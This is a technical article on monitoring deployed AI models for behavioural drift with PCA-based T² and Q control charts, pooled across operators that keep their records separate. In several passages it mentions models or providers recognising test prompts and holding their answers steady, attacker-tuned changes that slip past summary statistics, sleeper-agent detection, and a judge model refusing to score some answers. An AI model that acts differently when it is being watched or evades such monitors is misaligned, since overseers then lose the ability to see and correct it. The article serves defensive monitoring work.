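# Control charts on principal-component residuals for detecting drift in deployed AI models across operators that keep their data separate

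## What the charts do and why several operators would share them

A control chart is a graph of a measurement over time, with limits that mark how far the measurement normally varies. Factories use them to detect when a production process has changed. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern one in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Later statisticians extended the idea to many correlated measurements at once, partly through principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

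AI models in daily use present a similar problem. An operator, meaning an organisation that runs a model for its own users and holds the resulting records, can measure every day how often the model refuses a request or how long its answers are, and wants to know when this behaviour drifts from normal. Several operators often run the same model from one provider, and they could gain from estimating its normal behaviour together, even though each may have to keep its users' records to itself.

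### A chart for one measurement

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to answer customers and charts its refusal rate. Each point on the chart covers a batch of conversations called a *window*, here one day's worth. Over some months of acceptable operation, the daily rate averages 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The usual chart has *control limits* three standard deviations above and below the mean, here at 5.2% and 2.8%. A day with 5.5% refusals is outside these limits, so it raises an alarm and somebody looks for the cause.

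Those months of acceptable operation are the *baseline period*, or Phase I in the control-chart literature. The insurer computes initial limits from them, investigates the windows that fall outside, discards any it finds faulty, and recomputes the limits. In the *monitoring period*, or Phase II, it tests new windows against the final limits.

The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that a window raises an alarm although nothing has changed. It is 0.27% for normally distributed data and three-standard-deviation limits. The *average run length* (ARL) is the mean number of windows until an alarm. If windows are independent, the ARL equals one divided by the alarm probability, so the insurer's daily chart would give a false alarm about every 370 days on average. A false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm per 100 windows on average, but run lengths vary widely, and half of all runs end by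 the 69th window. If a busy week pushes refusals up for several days in a row, the windows are no longer independent and these figures can be wrong.

The ARL also measures how fast a chart detects a real change. If the refusal rate rises by one standard deviation, to 4.4%, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away. Each window then has a 2.3% chance of an alarm, and the NIST handbook gives an ARL of 44 windows. After a shift of three standard deviations, the ARL is 2. Small shifts therefore go unnoticed for weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up successive deviations from the mean, detects them sooner. One design in the same handbook detects the one-standard-deviation shift in about 10 windows, with fewer false alarms than the ordinary chart.

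The mathematics does not determine the false-alarm rate. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls the customary rate of two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number" and bases the choice on how much risk managers will accept. Narrower limits catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms, so people spend more time looking for causes that do not exist.

### Several measurements at once

An operator will usually track more than refusals. The *behaviour vector* is the list of numbers that describes what the model did in one window, such as refusal rate, answer length and averaged embedding coordinates (numerical summaries of what a text is about). If the operator keeps a separate chart for each number, false alarms add up. With ten independent metrics, each with a 0.27% chance of a false alarm per window, some chart gives a false alarm about every 37 windows.

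Widening the limits on each chart corrects the excess false alarms if the metrics are independent. If they are correlated, the textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* warns of a greater chance of missing a real change. *Multivariate Control Chart*, from the statistical software maker JMP, gives an example with two variables whose correlation is about 0.8. One observation looks ordinary on each variable's separate chart but lies clearly outside the cloud of points that the two variables form together.

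The insurer's metrics could also each stay within their usual range while the relation between them breaks. Suppose it tracks average answer length and the share of answers that contain a list. Longer answers contain lists more often, so suppose the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8. One day, answer length is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and list share is 1.2 below its own. Neither is close to a limit of 3, but the gap between them is 2.7. With this correlation, the gap has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or 0.63, so that day's gap is about 4.3 standard deviations from its mean. Normal data would produce a gap that large about once in 50,000 windows.

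PCA finds such relations without anyone having to guess which pairs to compare. For these two metrics the first principal component is the direction in which both rise and fall together, and it carries 90% of the variance. The second is the direction in which they move apart, with the other 10%. An analyst who keeps only the first component has a *retained subspace* of one dimension, and the leftover direction is the *residual subspace*, in which normal data vary little. Three days, with every figure in standard deviations of the quantity concerned, look like this:

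| Day | Answer length | List share | Along the retained direction | Along the residual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1.5 | +1.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Relation broken | +1.5 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Unusually large joint movement | +3.4 | +3.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

The charts plot two statistics. Hotelling's T² is the squared distance from the baseline mean, with each direction scaled by its normal variance. Computed in the retained subspace, it picks out the third day. Q is the squared length of the part of the vector that the retained components do not reproduce, and it picks out the second day. With two metrics a scatter plot would work as well, but fifty metrics have 1,225 pairs, which is too many scatter plots to watch.

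The statistician Harold Hotelling published the T² method for quality control in 1947, using the air testing of bombsights as the example. His chart considers all measurements jointly. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) explains that this detects changes better than separate charts do. The chart requires an estimate of the covariance matrix, which records how each measurement varies alone and with every other. For 50 metrics the matrix has 1,275 distinct entries, and estimating them takes a long baseline. Reducing the data with PCA became a popular remedy.

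The residuals needed their own test, and Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, proposed one for single observations and another for groups. They assumed a known covariance matrix, which they thought reasonable for many quality-control applications. PCA then became a standard tool for detecting faults in chemical plants and other complex processes, where the number of recorded variables kept growing. A plant that makes the same product for years can collect enough data to nearly meet the assumption of a known covariance matrix, but an operator whose provider replaces the AI model every few months has far less data for estimating it.

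### What an alarm can mean

An AI service can drift for three reasons. The provider may change the model, for instance with new weights or a stricter safety filter. The users may change, or ask about different things. Or the correct answer to the same question may change while the model and users stay the same.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, uses the established names for three kinds of drift. *Data drift* is a shift in the inputs away from the training data. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outputs the model should predict. *Label drift* is a shift in the model's predictions, and it usually accompanies one of the others.

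A chart of the behaviour vector responds to changes in both the model and its users, and cannot by itself distinguish the two. It may not respond at all to concept drift. After a change in tax law, for example, customers may ask the same questions and get the same answers as before, although those answers are now wrong. Only a comparison with correct answers would reveal the errors, and operators often do not have correct answers while the system is running. Naveed and colleagues note that monitoring then uses shifts in inputs and predictions as proxies for performance.

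The model can also change the outcomes used to judge it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) applies control charts to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust the model book follow-up appointments for the patients it rates as high-risk. Some of those patients then avoid readmission, so the model appears less accurate even though it has not changed. A chart that ignores this effect can raise too many false alarms or miss a real decline in accuracy.

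None of these charts measures harm. NIST calls a process "in control" when it is statistically predictable, and a process can be predictably bad. If the insurer's model gave wrong advice in 5% of its answers throughout the baseline period, that error rate is part of the normal pattern and raises no alarm. An update that halves the errors may raise one. Engineers use separate specification limits to judge whether a product will do its job. An AI operator needs an equivalent, and people to apply it. In the arrangement that Feng and colleagues describe, a quality assurance team investigates the possible causes of each alarm and decides what to correct.

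There is little good evidence on how well monitoring works in live AI services. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from vendor publications and other unreviewed sources. The long record of T² and Q in chemical plants is a reason to try them on AI models, but it is weak evidence that they will work there.

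### One model, several operators

For example, five insurers might use the same provider's model. Each insurer computes the same metrics in the same way from its own conversations each day, and those conversations are not allowed to leave the company.

The simplest reason to cooperate is that operators can collect a baseline sooner. Chang and Ghafariasl cite a guideline of 100 to 125 observations for setting up a chart. One insurer with one window a day needs more than three months to reach 100, and by then the provider may have released another version of the model. Five insurers together have 100 windows after 20 days. Pooling helps only to the extent that the insurers' normal patterns agree, and an insurer that sells travel policies may see quite different conversations from one that sells pensions.

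Cooperation also helps operators find the cause of a shift. If all five insurers see a shift on the same day, the model is the first place to look, whereas a shift at only one suggests a change in its own users or settings. A lone operator can't make this comparison. The inference can still fail, since a storm or a news story may change what customers everywhere ask about.

The five insurers' data can be seen as one large table, with a row for each window and a column for each metric. Each insurer holds all the columns for its own rows, which is called a *same-variables split*, or horizontal partition. In a *same-cases split*, or vertical partition, the parties hold different columns for the same rows. For example, the provider might know the response time and computing load on each of one insurer's days, while the insurer knows the refusals and complaints. The type of split matters because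 PCA depends on how metrics vary together. An insurer in the same-variables split can compute the covariance of any two metrics from its own windows, but in the same-cases example neither party can compute the covariance of response time and complaints without some exchange with the other.

### Duties to monitor and limits on sharing

In the European Union, part of the pressure to monitor comes from the AI Act, which calls operators "deployers". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of systems classed as high-risk under the Act must monitor them as the provider instructs and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must also alert the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must also monitor these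 systems after sale, according to the Commission's *Article 72* page, and the data they analyse may come from deployers.

The deployers' duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Many customer assistants will fall outside the high-risk class, and their operators will monitor them by choice or because a contract requires it.

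The duty to monitor does not give operators general permission to share data. The same regulation states that EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data processed under it. Providers and deployers may exceptionally use special categories of personal data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias, but only if no other party receives or gains access to the data. Under that permission, an operator checking whether its model treats patients with a particular illness differently could not send the underlying records to the other operators or to the provider.

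Federated PCA lets several data holders compute one PCA without exchanging their records, so it suits these constraints better than a common database does. The operators share summaries, such as means and covariances, but not the conversations themselves. A summary may still contain personal data, since a mean over a handful of conversations can reveal a good deal about the people in them.

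## Choosing what to measure about the model's behaviour

An operator usually builds the behaviour vector for a window in two steps. First it computes the same numbers for every interaction: 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the number of calls to outside tools, and so on. Then it averages each number over the window. If f(i) is the list for interaction i and the window holds n interactions, the behaviour vector is

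x = [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n)] / n

One day's vector at an insurer might begin (0.02, 210, 0.35), meaning a 2% refusal rate, an average answer length of 210 tokens and an average of 0.35 tool calls per answer.

Averaging loses information. If half the answers become much shorter and the other half much longer, the average length can stay the same. An operator that wants to detect this can add another entry, such as the share of answers longer than 500 tokens. The charts cannot detect a change that affects none of the entries in the vector, however large the change is.

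### Four sources of measurements

| Source | Drift it can show | Cost | What it discloses about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and rates | More refusals, longer answers, failed or repeated tool calls | Very low, since most logs already contain them | Little in a large window |
| Scores from an automated judge | Changes in quality or safety that only a reader would notice | One more model call per scored answer | The score discloses little, but the judge reads the conversation |
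| Embeddings or internal activations | Shifts in topic, tone or style that nobody named in advance | Milliseconds per answer for embeddings; activations require access to the model's internals | Averages disclose common topics; the numbers for a single answer disclose much more |
| Token probabilities | Changes in the model's parameters, numerical precision or settings | Very low where the provider returns them | Full lists can disclose the user's request |

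Counts are a natural start, but they can look normal while an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools) works badly. Naveed and colleagues warn that checking only an agent's final response can miss loops, unnecessary tool calls and correct answers reached through an unsafe action. Counting the calls in each task would reveal a loop, but not a valid call with a badly chosen value.

An automated judge is a second language model that scores answers against written criteria. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used one to label the answers of two small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Judging the same 600 replies twice gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' own answers.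 More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better judge would. Judging 10,000 conversations a day, each 1,500 tokens long, costs $15 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Judging a random tenth of them costs $1.50 but makes the standard error about three times as large.

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The one in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) produces 384 numbers per text in about 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor, so 10,000 answers take about 80 seconds. The covariance matrix of 384 numbers has 73,920 distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from 100 windows. Operators would first have to reduce each embedding to perhaps ten numbers, all using the same reduction.

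Averaged embeddings have the same weakness as averaged lengths. *How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) constructs a ring of points with the same mean and covariance as a filled disc, so no chart of those quantities can distinguish the two. A kernel two-sample test can detect such changes because it compares whole distributions. In Kaleche's experiments, it still detected changes that an attacker had tuned to evade the other statistics. But it requires the individual embeddings, which operators have more reason to keep private than averages.

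Activations are the numbers inside the model while it processes a text. The provider can read them, but an operator that reaches the model only through the provider's API (the interface through which programs send requests) cannot. Activations are sensitive to changes in the model but hard to interpret. Kaplan fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on correct medical advice and then on harmful advice. The correct advice moved a reading meant to track power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful advice did, although it had not made the model's behaviour less aligned.

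A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. An operator could chart the average of these values over the model's answers, though the average would also change if users asked harder questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows how to recover hidden prompts from these values, so the full lists need the same protection as the conversations.

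### How many interactions a window needs

A rate p measured over n independent interactions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a refusal rate of 2%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points over 100 interactions and 0.14 over 10,000.

If a model normally refuses in 2% of interactions, control limits set at three standard errors for windows of 100 interactions lie at 6.2% and below zero. The chart therefore can't detect a fall in refusals, and it signals a rise only when a window contains seven or more. That happens by chance in about 0.4% of windows, three times as often as the normal distribution predicts for one limit. With 10,000 interactions the limits are 1.6% and 2.4%, and the normal approximation is much better, but an operator with 100 conversations a day would need more than three months to fill one window. Weekly windows of 700 would have a standard error of 0.53 percentage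 points.

Measuring rare behaviours takes even more data. Kaplan calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between misalignment rates of 0.4% and 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

The formula assumes that interactions are independent, but they often aren't. One user may send ten similar requests in an afternoon, for example. In Kaplan's tests, which asked each question in six wordings, correlation between answers increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. If correlation also tripled the variance here, the standard error over 10,000 conversations would be 0.24 points instead of 0.14.

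Larger windows also do not reduce real variation from day to day. The insurer in the earlier example had a mean refusal rate of 4.0% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If it handles 10,000 conversations a day, random sampling accounts for only 0.2 points of that standard deviation, and differences between days account for 0.35 (the squares of the two add up to the square of the total). Limits from the sampling formula alone would be half as wide as they should be, so the operator should estimate the spread from its baseline windows.

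If one operator has 100 conversations a day and another has 10,000, the sampling variance of the daily refusal rate is a hundred times larger for the smaller operator. Calculating each rate over the same number of conversations avoids this, but then the operators' rates don't cover the same days.

### Identical definitions at every operator

Suppose one insurer counts only complete refusals and finds a rate of 2%, while another also counts partial refusals and finds 3%. Because the definitions differ, the gap is not evidence that the model behaves differently for the two insurers. If the first insurer later adopts the second's definition, its chart jumps by one percentage point, about seven standard errors with 10,000 interactions, and raises a false alarm.

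The rules must also cover what to leave out. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which measures how much answers vary when nothing has changed, excludes runs that end in errors or refusals. An operator that did the same when calculating average answer length would usually report a higher figure than one that counted its short refusals.

Operators need to choose judge models with the same care. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), judge models from two families read the same free-text decisions. They agreed on 99.3% of the decisions where both gave a verdict, but the Claude Opus judge refused to score 294 answers about two veterinary dilemmas, and the GPT judge gave a clear verdict on 291 of those. An operator using the Claude judge would therefore have been missing scores that an operator using the GPT judge had.

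A judge does not have to be perfect because, as Kaplan points out, its biases cancel when it scores the model both before and after a change, unless it can't detect any part of that change. The biases no longer cancel if the judge itself changes, which can happen without notice when it runs behind a provider's API. An open-weight judge with fixed settings is safer. Operators can also have the judge rescore a stored set of answers every week. If those scores move, the judge has changed.

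All operators have to use the same embedding model. The seventeenth coordinate from one model has no relation to the seventeenth from another, so a joint covariance matrix that mixed the two would be meaningless. Summary distances also differ between embedding models. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, used three embedding models to compare several language models, and found similar rankings but different absolute scores. Updating the embedding model causes the same problem. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) shows that safety classifiers trained on one version's embeddings can fail when the embeddings shift. All operators therefore have to change versions on the same day and collect a new baseline.

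### Changed users or a changed model

Metrics from live traffic depend on the requests as well as on the model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups silent provider updates and input shifts into one class of failure with the same warning signs, including answer length and similarity to earlier outputs. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) adds causes in the operator's own systems, such as a wrong temperature (the setting that controls randomness in token choice). Li and colleagues reworded requests to nine mostly older language models without changing the meaning, and the embeddings of the answers moved apart although the models had not changed.

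Who uses the model can change too. Feng and colleagues note that clinicians may consult a risk model only for difficult cases, or in settings for which nobody intended it. One remedy they mention is to reweight the monitoring data to match a target population. For refusals, an operator can sort requests into types, compute the refusal rate r for each type, and combine the rates with fixed weights w taken from the baseline period:

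adjusted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose 90% of the insurer's baseline requests concern claims, of which the model refuses 1%, and 10% are medical questions, of which it refuses 8%. The overall refusal rate is 1.7%. After an advertising campaign for health policies, medical questions rise to 20% of requests and the overall rate rises to 2.4%. With 10,000 conversations, this increase is more than five standard errors, so the chart raises an alarm although the model has not changed. The adjusted rate stays at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. Adjustment can also reveal a change that is not visible in the raw rate. If the medical share falls to 5% while refusals of claims questions rise to 1.4%, the raw rate stays at 1.7% but the adjusted rate rises to 2.1%.

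The same weights can adjust every entry in the vector, and if all operators use them, differences in request mix between operators also shrink. But the adjustment corrects only for the types in the list, so harder questions within a type still look like drift. Rare types also make it noisy. In a window of 1,000 requests, the standard error is 0.4 points with 100 medical questions and 0.9 points with ten. The model also partly determines the mix, because users may rephrase a refused question as a different type, and the adjustment would then remove part of a real change.

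A program has to read requests to sort them, but it can run inside the operator's own systems. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system, in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that tracks requests through structured features instead of raw text. Five insurers could agree on such features and share only the proportion of requests in each category.

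### A fixed set of test prompts

The other remedy is to avoid live traffic and have every operator send the model the same prompts at regular times, with the same settings, and score the answers in the same way. Because the prompts never change, a change in users cannot cause a shift in the scores. The prompts contain no user data, so operators can exchange complete answers and do not need federated PCA. A shared chart on live traffic justifies its extra work only if it does better than this method.

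The cheapest test uses a single prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the log-probabilities over time. They queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them. Running the test hourly costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two tests that use longer answers or exam questions. It was also better at detecting small changes that the researchers had made themselves. They suggest that cumulative-sum charts could improve the method, which would bring it close to ordinary process control.

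For endpoints that return no probabilities, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the model can make one of the two disappear from the answers. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred because requests for one Mistral model had started going to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

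These tests can show that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters to users. A larger set of questions can measure particular behaviours. Kaplan wrote 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires. When a model gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, the set could detect a drop of about 3 percentage points. For models that gave it less often, the smallest detectable drop was 6.5 to 11 percentage points.

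### Changes measured in deployed models

Researchers reported changes in ChatGPT's behaviour as early as 2023, and recent studies with repeated prompts show that behaviour still changes under an unchanged model name. Huang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, under a name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. With reasoning turned off, the effect of answer order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1, though this is based on only 11 groups of questions. A related measure of how the answer depends on whether the question asks "approve" or "oppose" stayed at −0.273. The model also began to refuse the two veterinary dilemmas. Huang could not identify the cause, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the software around the model, such as routing and safety classifiers, can change.

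A single summary score could have missed this change. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though some kinds had clearly shifted. Both results support using a vector of separate metrics, which T² and Q can monitor together.

The largest reported change is in ChatGPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares API tests from August and October 2025. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and by October the ratio had reversed. ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark's published results, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test may explain part of the reversal.

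Smaller movements are harder to separate from chance. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots scored the same items repeatedly in the weeks before the November 2026 US elections. For four model settings, scores of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. This includes the ordinary variation between two runs, so only part of it is drift. That variation also differs by model, so each model needs its own baseline. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6% of the time.

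There is less evidence about agents. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but the figure comes from a simulation of 847 workflows, so we can infer little from it about deployed agents.

### What fixed prompts miss

A fixed set of test prompts covers only the situations its designers thought of. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that remember their users' preferences. Remembered traits such as impatience or thrift changed the values in tool calls to which they were irrelevant. Across eight models, the rate of degraded values was 0.38 to 0.83 with such memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. Because the model is the same in both cases, test prompts without a user's memories would not reveal the degradation.

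The model's settings also affect what a test detects. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, on medical advice of which 75% was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to the resource questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. If the shared test uses reasoning and one insurer turns it off to save money, the test can miss a large change in the answers that insurer's customers receive. To detect such changes, each operator can send the prompts through its own product, with its own instructions and settings, as well as directly to the model.

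Small tests can also miss faults that affect only some requests. In 2025, software faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount. If 16% of requests are affected at random, a test of three requests will include none of them 59% of the time. Live traffic includes the affected requests, so if their refusal rate rose from 2% to 7%, the overall rate would reach 2.8%, above the control limit of 2.4% for a window of 10,000 requests.

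Finally, the model or its provider may treat tests differently from real use. Two judges gave Kaplan's questions a rating of about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, but Kaplan could not rule out an effect. A provider could also recognise monitoring prompts and keep the answers to them constant.

A chart on live traffic can cover memory, local settings and partial faults, but changes among users must not trigger too many false alarms. None of these studies ran a fixed test set and a live chart together on the same service, so they don't show which would detect a real change first.

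## Fitting the baseline and computing T² and Q

A single operator can set up both charts from a table of baseline windows, with one row per window and one column per metric. The operator removes faulty windows, puts the metrics on a common scale, finds the principal components, decides how many to keep, and calculates a limit for each statistic. Suppose an insurer has 100 daily windows and four metrics: average answer length, the share of answers that contain a list, tool calls per answer, and the share of answers that cite a policy document.

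### Cleaning the baseline

Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, advise leaving out of the baseline any case that should raise an alarm if it recurred. The insurer would therefore drop days with an outage or a faulty update. It would then fit a first model to the remaining days and investigate those with unusually high T² or Q, to find faults that nobody noticed at the time.

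One round of removing outliers may not be enough, because large faults inflate the estimated variance and hide smaller ones. Nomikos and MacGregor's first analysis of 55 batches from a DuPont polymer reactor picked out seven. When they removed the extreme batches and refitted the model, another group stood out, including two batches with unacceptable product. Their final baseline contained 36 batches. In an example in *Multivariate Control Charts*, two of 20 groups of measurements exceed the first limit, and a third exceeds the limit only after the analyst removes those two.

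The insurer should not delete a window just because it is above a limit. At the 1% level, 100 normal windows will on average include one above the T² limit and one above the Q limit. Deleting them without finding a cause makes the estimated variance too small, and the finished charts then raise too many false alarms.

### Scaling the metrics and finding the components

The insurer subtracts each metric's baseline mean and divides by its baseline standard deviation:

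z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Standardizing a metric means subtracting its baseline mean and dividing by its baseline standard deviation. If answer length has a mean of 210 tokens and a standard deviation of 10, a day with an average of 225 tokens gets z = 1.5. New windows use the same baseline means and standard deviations. Without standardizing, the result would depend on the units. Answer length would have a variance of 100 and a list share with a standard deviation of 0.03 would have a variance of 0.0009, so the first component would consist almost entirely of answer length. Standardizing gives every metric the same weight, but if a metric hardly varied during the baseline period, dividing by its tiny standard deviation can turn a trivial change into a large one.

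The covariance matrix of the scaled metrics is their correlation matrix R. PCA decomposes it as

R = PΛPᵀ

The columns of P are the components, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The diagonal matrix Λ contains the eigenvalues λ, each the variance along one component. With four scaled metrics, the eigenvalues add up to 4.

Suppose that answer length and list share have a correlation of 0.75, as do tool calls and citations, and that every other pair has a correlation of 0.35 or 0.40. The decomposition is then:

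| Component | Length | Lists | Tool calls | Citations | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% |

Along component 1, all four metrics rise and fall together. Along component 2, length and lists rise when tool calls and citations fall, and vice versa. Components 3 and 4 cover days when length and lists diverge from each other, or when tool calls and citations do. Both kinds of divergence are rare in normal operation.

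A window's *score* t on a component is its position along that direction: multiply each z by the number in the table and add the results. If the insurer keeps the first k of p components, the two statistics are

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

Q = tₖ₊₁² + … + tₚ²

T² divides each squared score by its normal variance, but Q does not. *The MVPMODEL Procedure*, in SAS's documentation, shows that T² equals Hotelling's original statistic when all p components are used. Many programs call Q the squared prediction error (SPE). JMP's *Statistical Details for Monitoring Statistics* (2026) describes a rescaled version of Q called DModX.

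### How many components to keep

Common rules for choosing k often give different answers. One keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. In the example, an 80% threshold keeps two components and a 90% threshold keeps three. The broken-stick rule compares each component's share with the expected length of the corresponding piece when a stick is broken at random into four. The expected length is 52% of the stick for the longest piece and 27% for the next. Component 1 explains 62.5% of the variance and component 2 explains 25%, so this rule keeps only component 1.

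Cross-validation tests how well the model predicts windows left out of the fit. The analyst leaves out one window, fits the model to the others, and measures the error on the missing window for each possible k. After repeating this for every window, the analyst stops adding components when they no longer reduce the total error enough. Nomikos and MacGregor recommend this approach for models that will monitor future data, but warn that it is not based on a sound statistical test. On their reactor data, the broken-stick rule gave two components, one cross-validation criterion gave three, and another allowed two or three. They kept three, which explained only about 57% of the variance, and attributed most of the rest to measurement noise and random variation between normal batches.

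The disagreement can be wider. In *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, Tamura and Tsujita applied four standard rules to 16 sensors in a simulated chemical plant and got 2, 3, 5 and 8 components. *OperAItor* (2026), which uses AI agents to run simulated chemical processes, keeps 23 of 42 components, enough to explain 95.6% of the variance. It estimates them from 3,040 baseline samples, about thirty times as many as the insurer has.

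The insurer keeps two components here. Its retained subspace has 87.5% of the variance.

### The limit for T²

The T² limit has to account for error in estimating both the baseline mean and the baseline covariance. Let d be the difference between a new window's k scores and their baseline mean. If each window's scores have covariance Σ, the mean of n baseline windows has covariance Σ/n, so d has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ. If Σ were known, dᵀΣ⁻¹d would equal (1 + 1/n)A, where A is a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom.

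The insurer has only the estimate S. A standard result for normal data states that

(n − 1)(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) / (dᵀS⁻¹d) = B

where B is another chi-square variable, independent of A, with n − k degrees of freedom. Rearranging gives

T² = dᵀS⁻¹d = (1 + 1/n)(n − 1)A/B

An F variable is the ratio of two independent chi-square variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. A/B is therefore k/(n − k) times an F variable, and the limit is

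T² limit = [k(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − k))] × F(k, n − k)

F(k, n − k) is the value that an F variable exceeds with the chosen probability. At 1%, with k = 2 and n = 100, the bracket is 2.04 and the F value is 4.83, so the limit is 9.9. If the parameters were known, the limit would be the chi-square value, 9.2. With only 20 baseline windows, the limit would be 13.3, so a short baseline makes the chart noticeably less sensitive.

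The derivation assumes that the behaviour vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, that windows are independent, and that the covariance is constant. Data from an AI model can violate all three assumptions. The formula is also exact only for k directions fixed in advance. PCA estimates its directions from the baseline, so the limit is approximate for component scores.

Baseline windows need a different limit. Each of them helped to determine the mean and covariance and so pulled both towards itself. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, give the limit for this case:

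baseline T² limit = [(n − 1)²/n] × β(k/2, (n − k − 1)/2)

where β stands for the matching value of a beta distribution. It is 8.9 in the example, and the insurer would use it when cleaning the baseline.

Software settings can unintentionally change these numbers. According to SAS's *MVPMONITOR Procedure*, the program uses the beta distribution by default and places half of the chosen error rate above the upper limit. An operator who enters 1% therefore gets an upper limit at the 0.5% level. Another operator who enters 1% for the same data in a one-sided program would get about twice as many false alarms.

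### The limit for Q

Q is a sum of squared scores with unequal variances, so it has no simple exact distribution. Jackson and Mudholkar's limit uses three sums over the residual eigenvalues:

θ₁ = Σλ, θ₂ = Σλ², θ₃ = Σλ³

It also uses an exponent, h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²). Raising Q/θ₁ to the power h₀ gives a nearly normal variable, with mean 1 + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁² and variance 2θ₂h₀²/θ₁². The limit is the upper point of that normal distribution, converted back to the scale of Q:

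Q limit = θ₁ × [1 + c√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀)

where c is the standard normal value for the chosen level, 2.326 for 1%.

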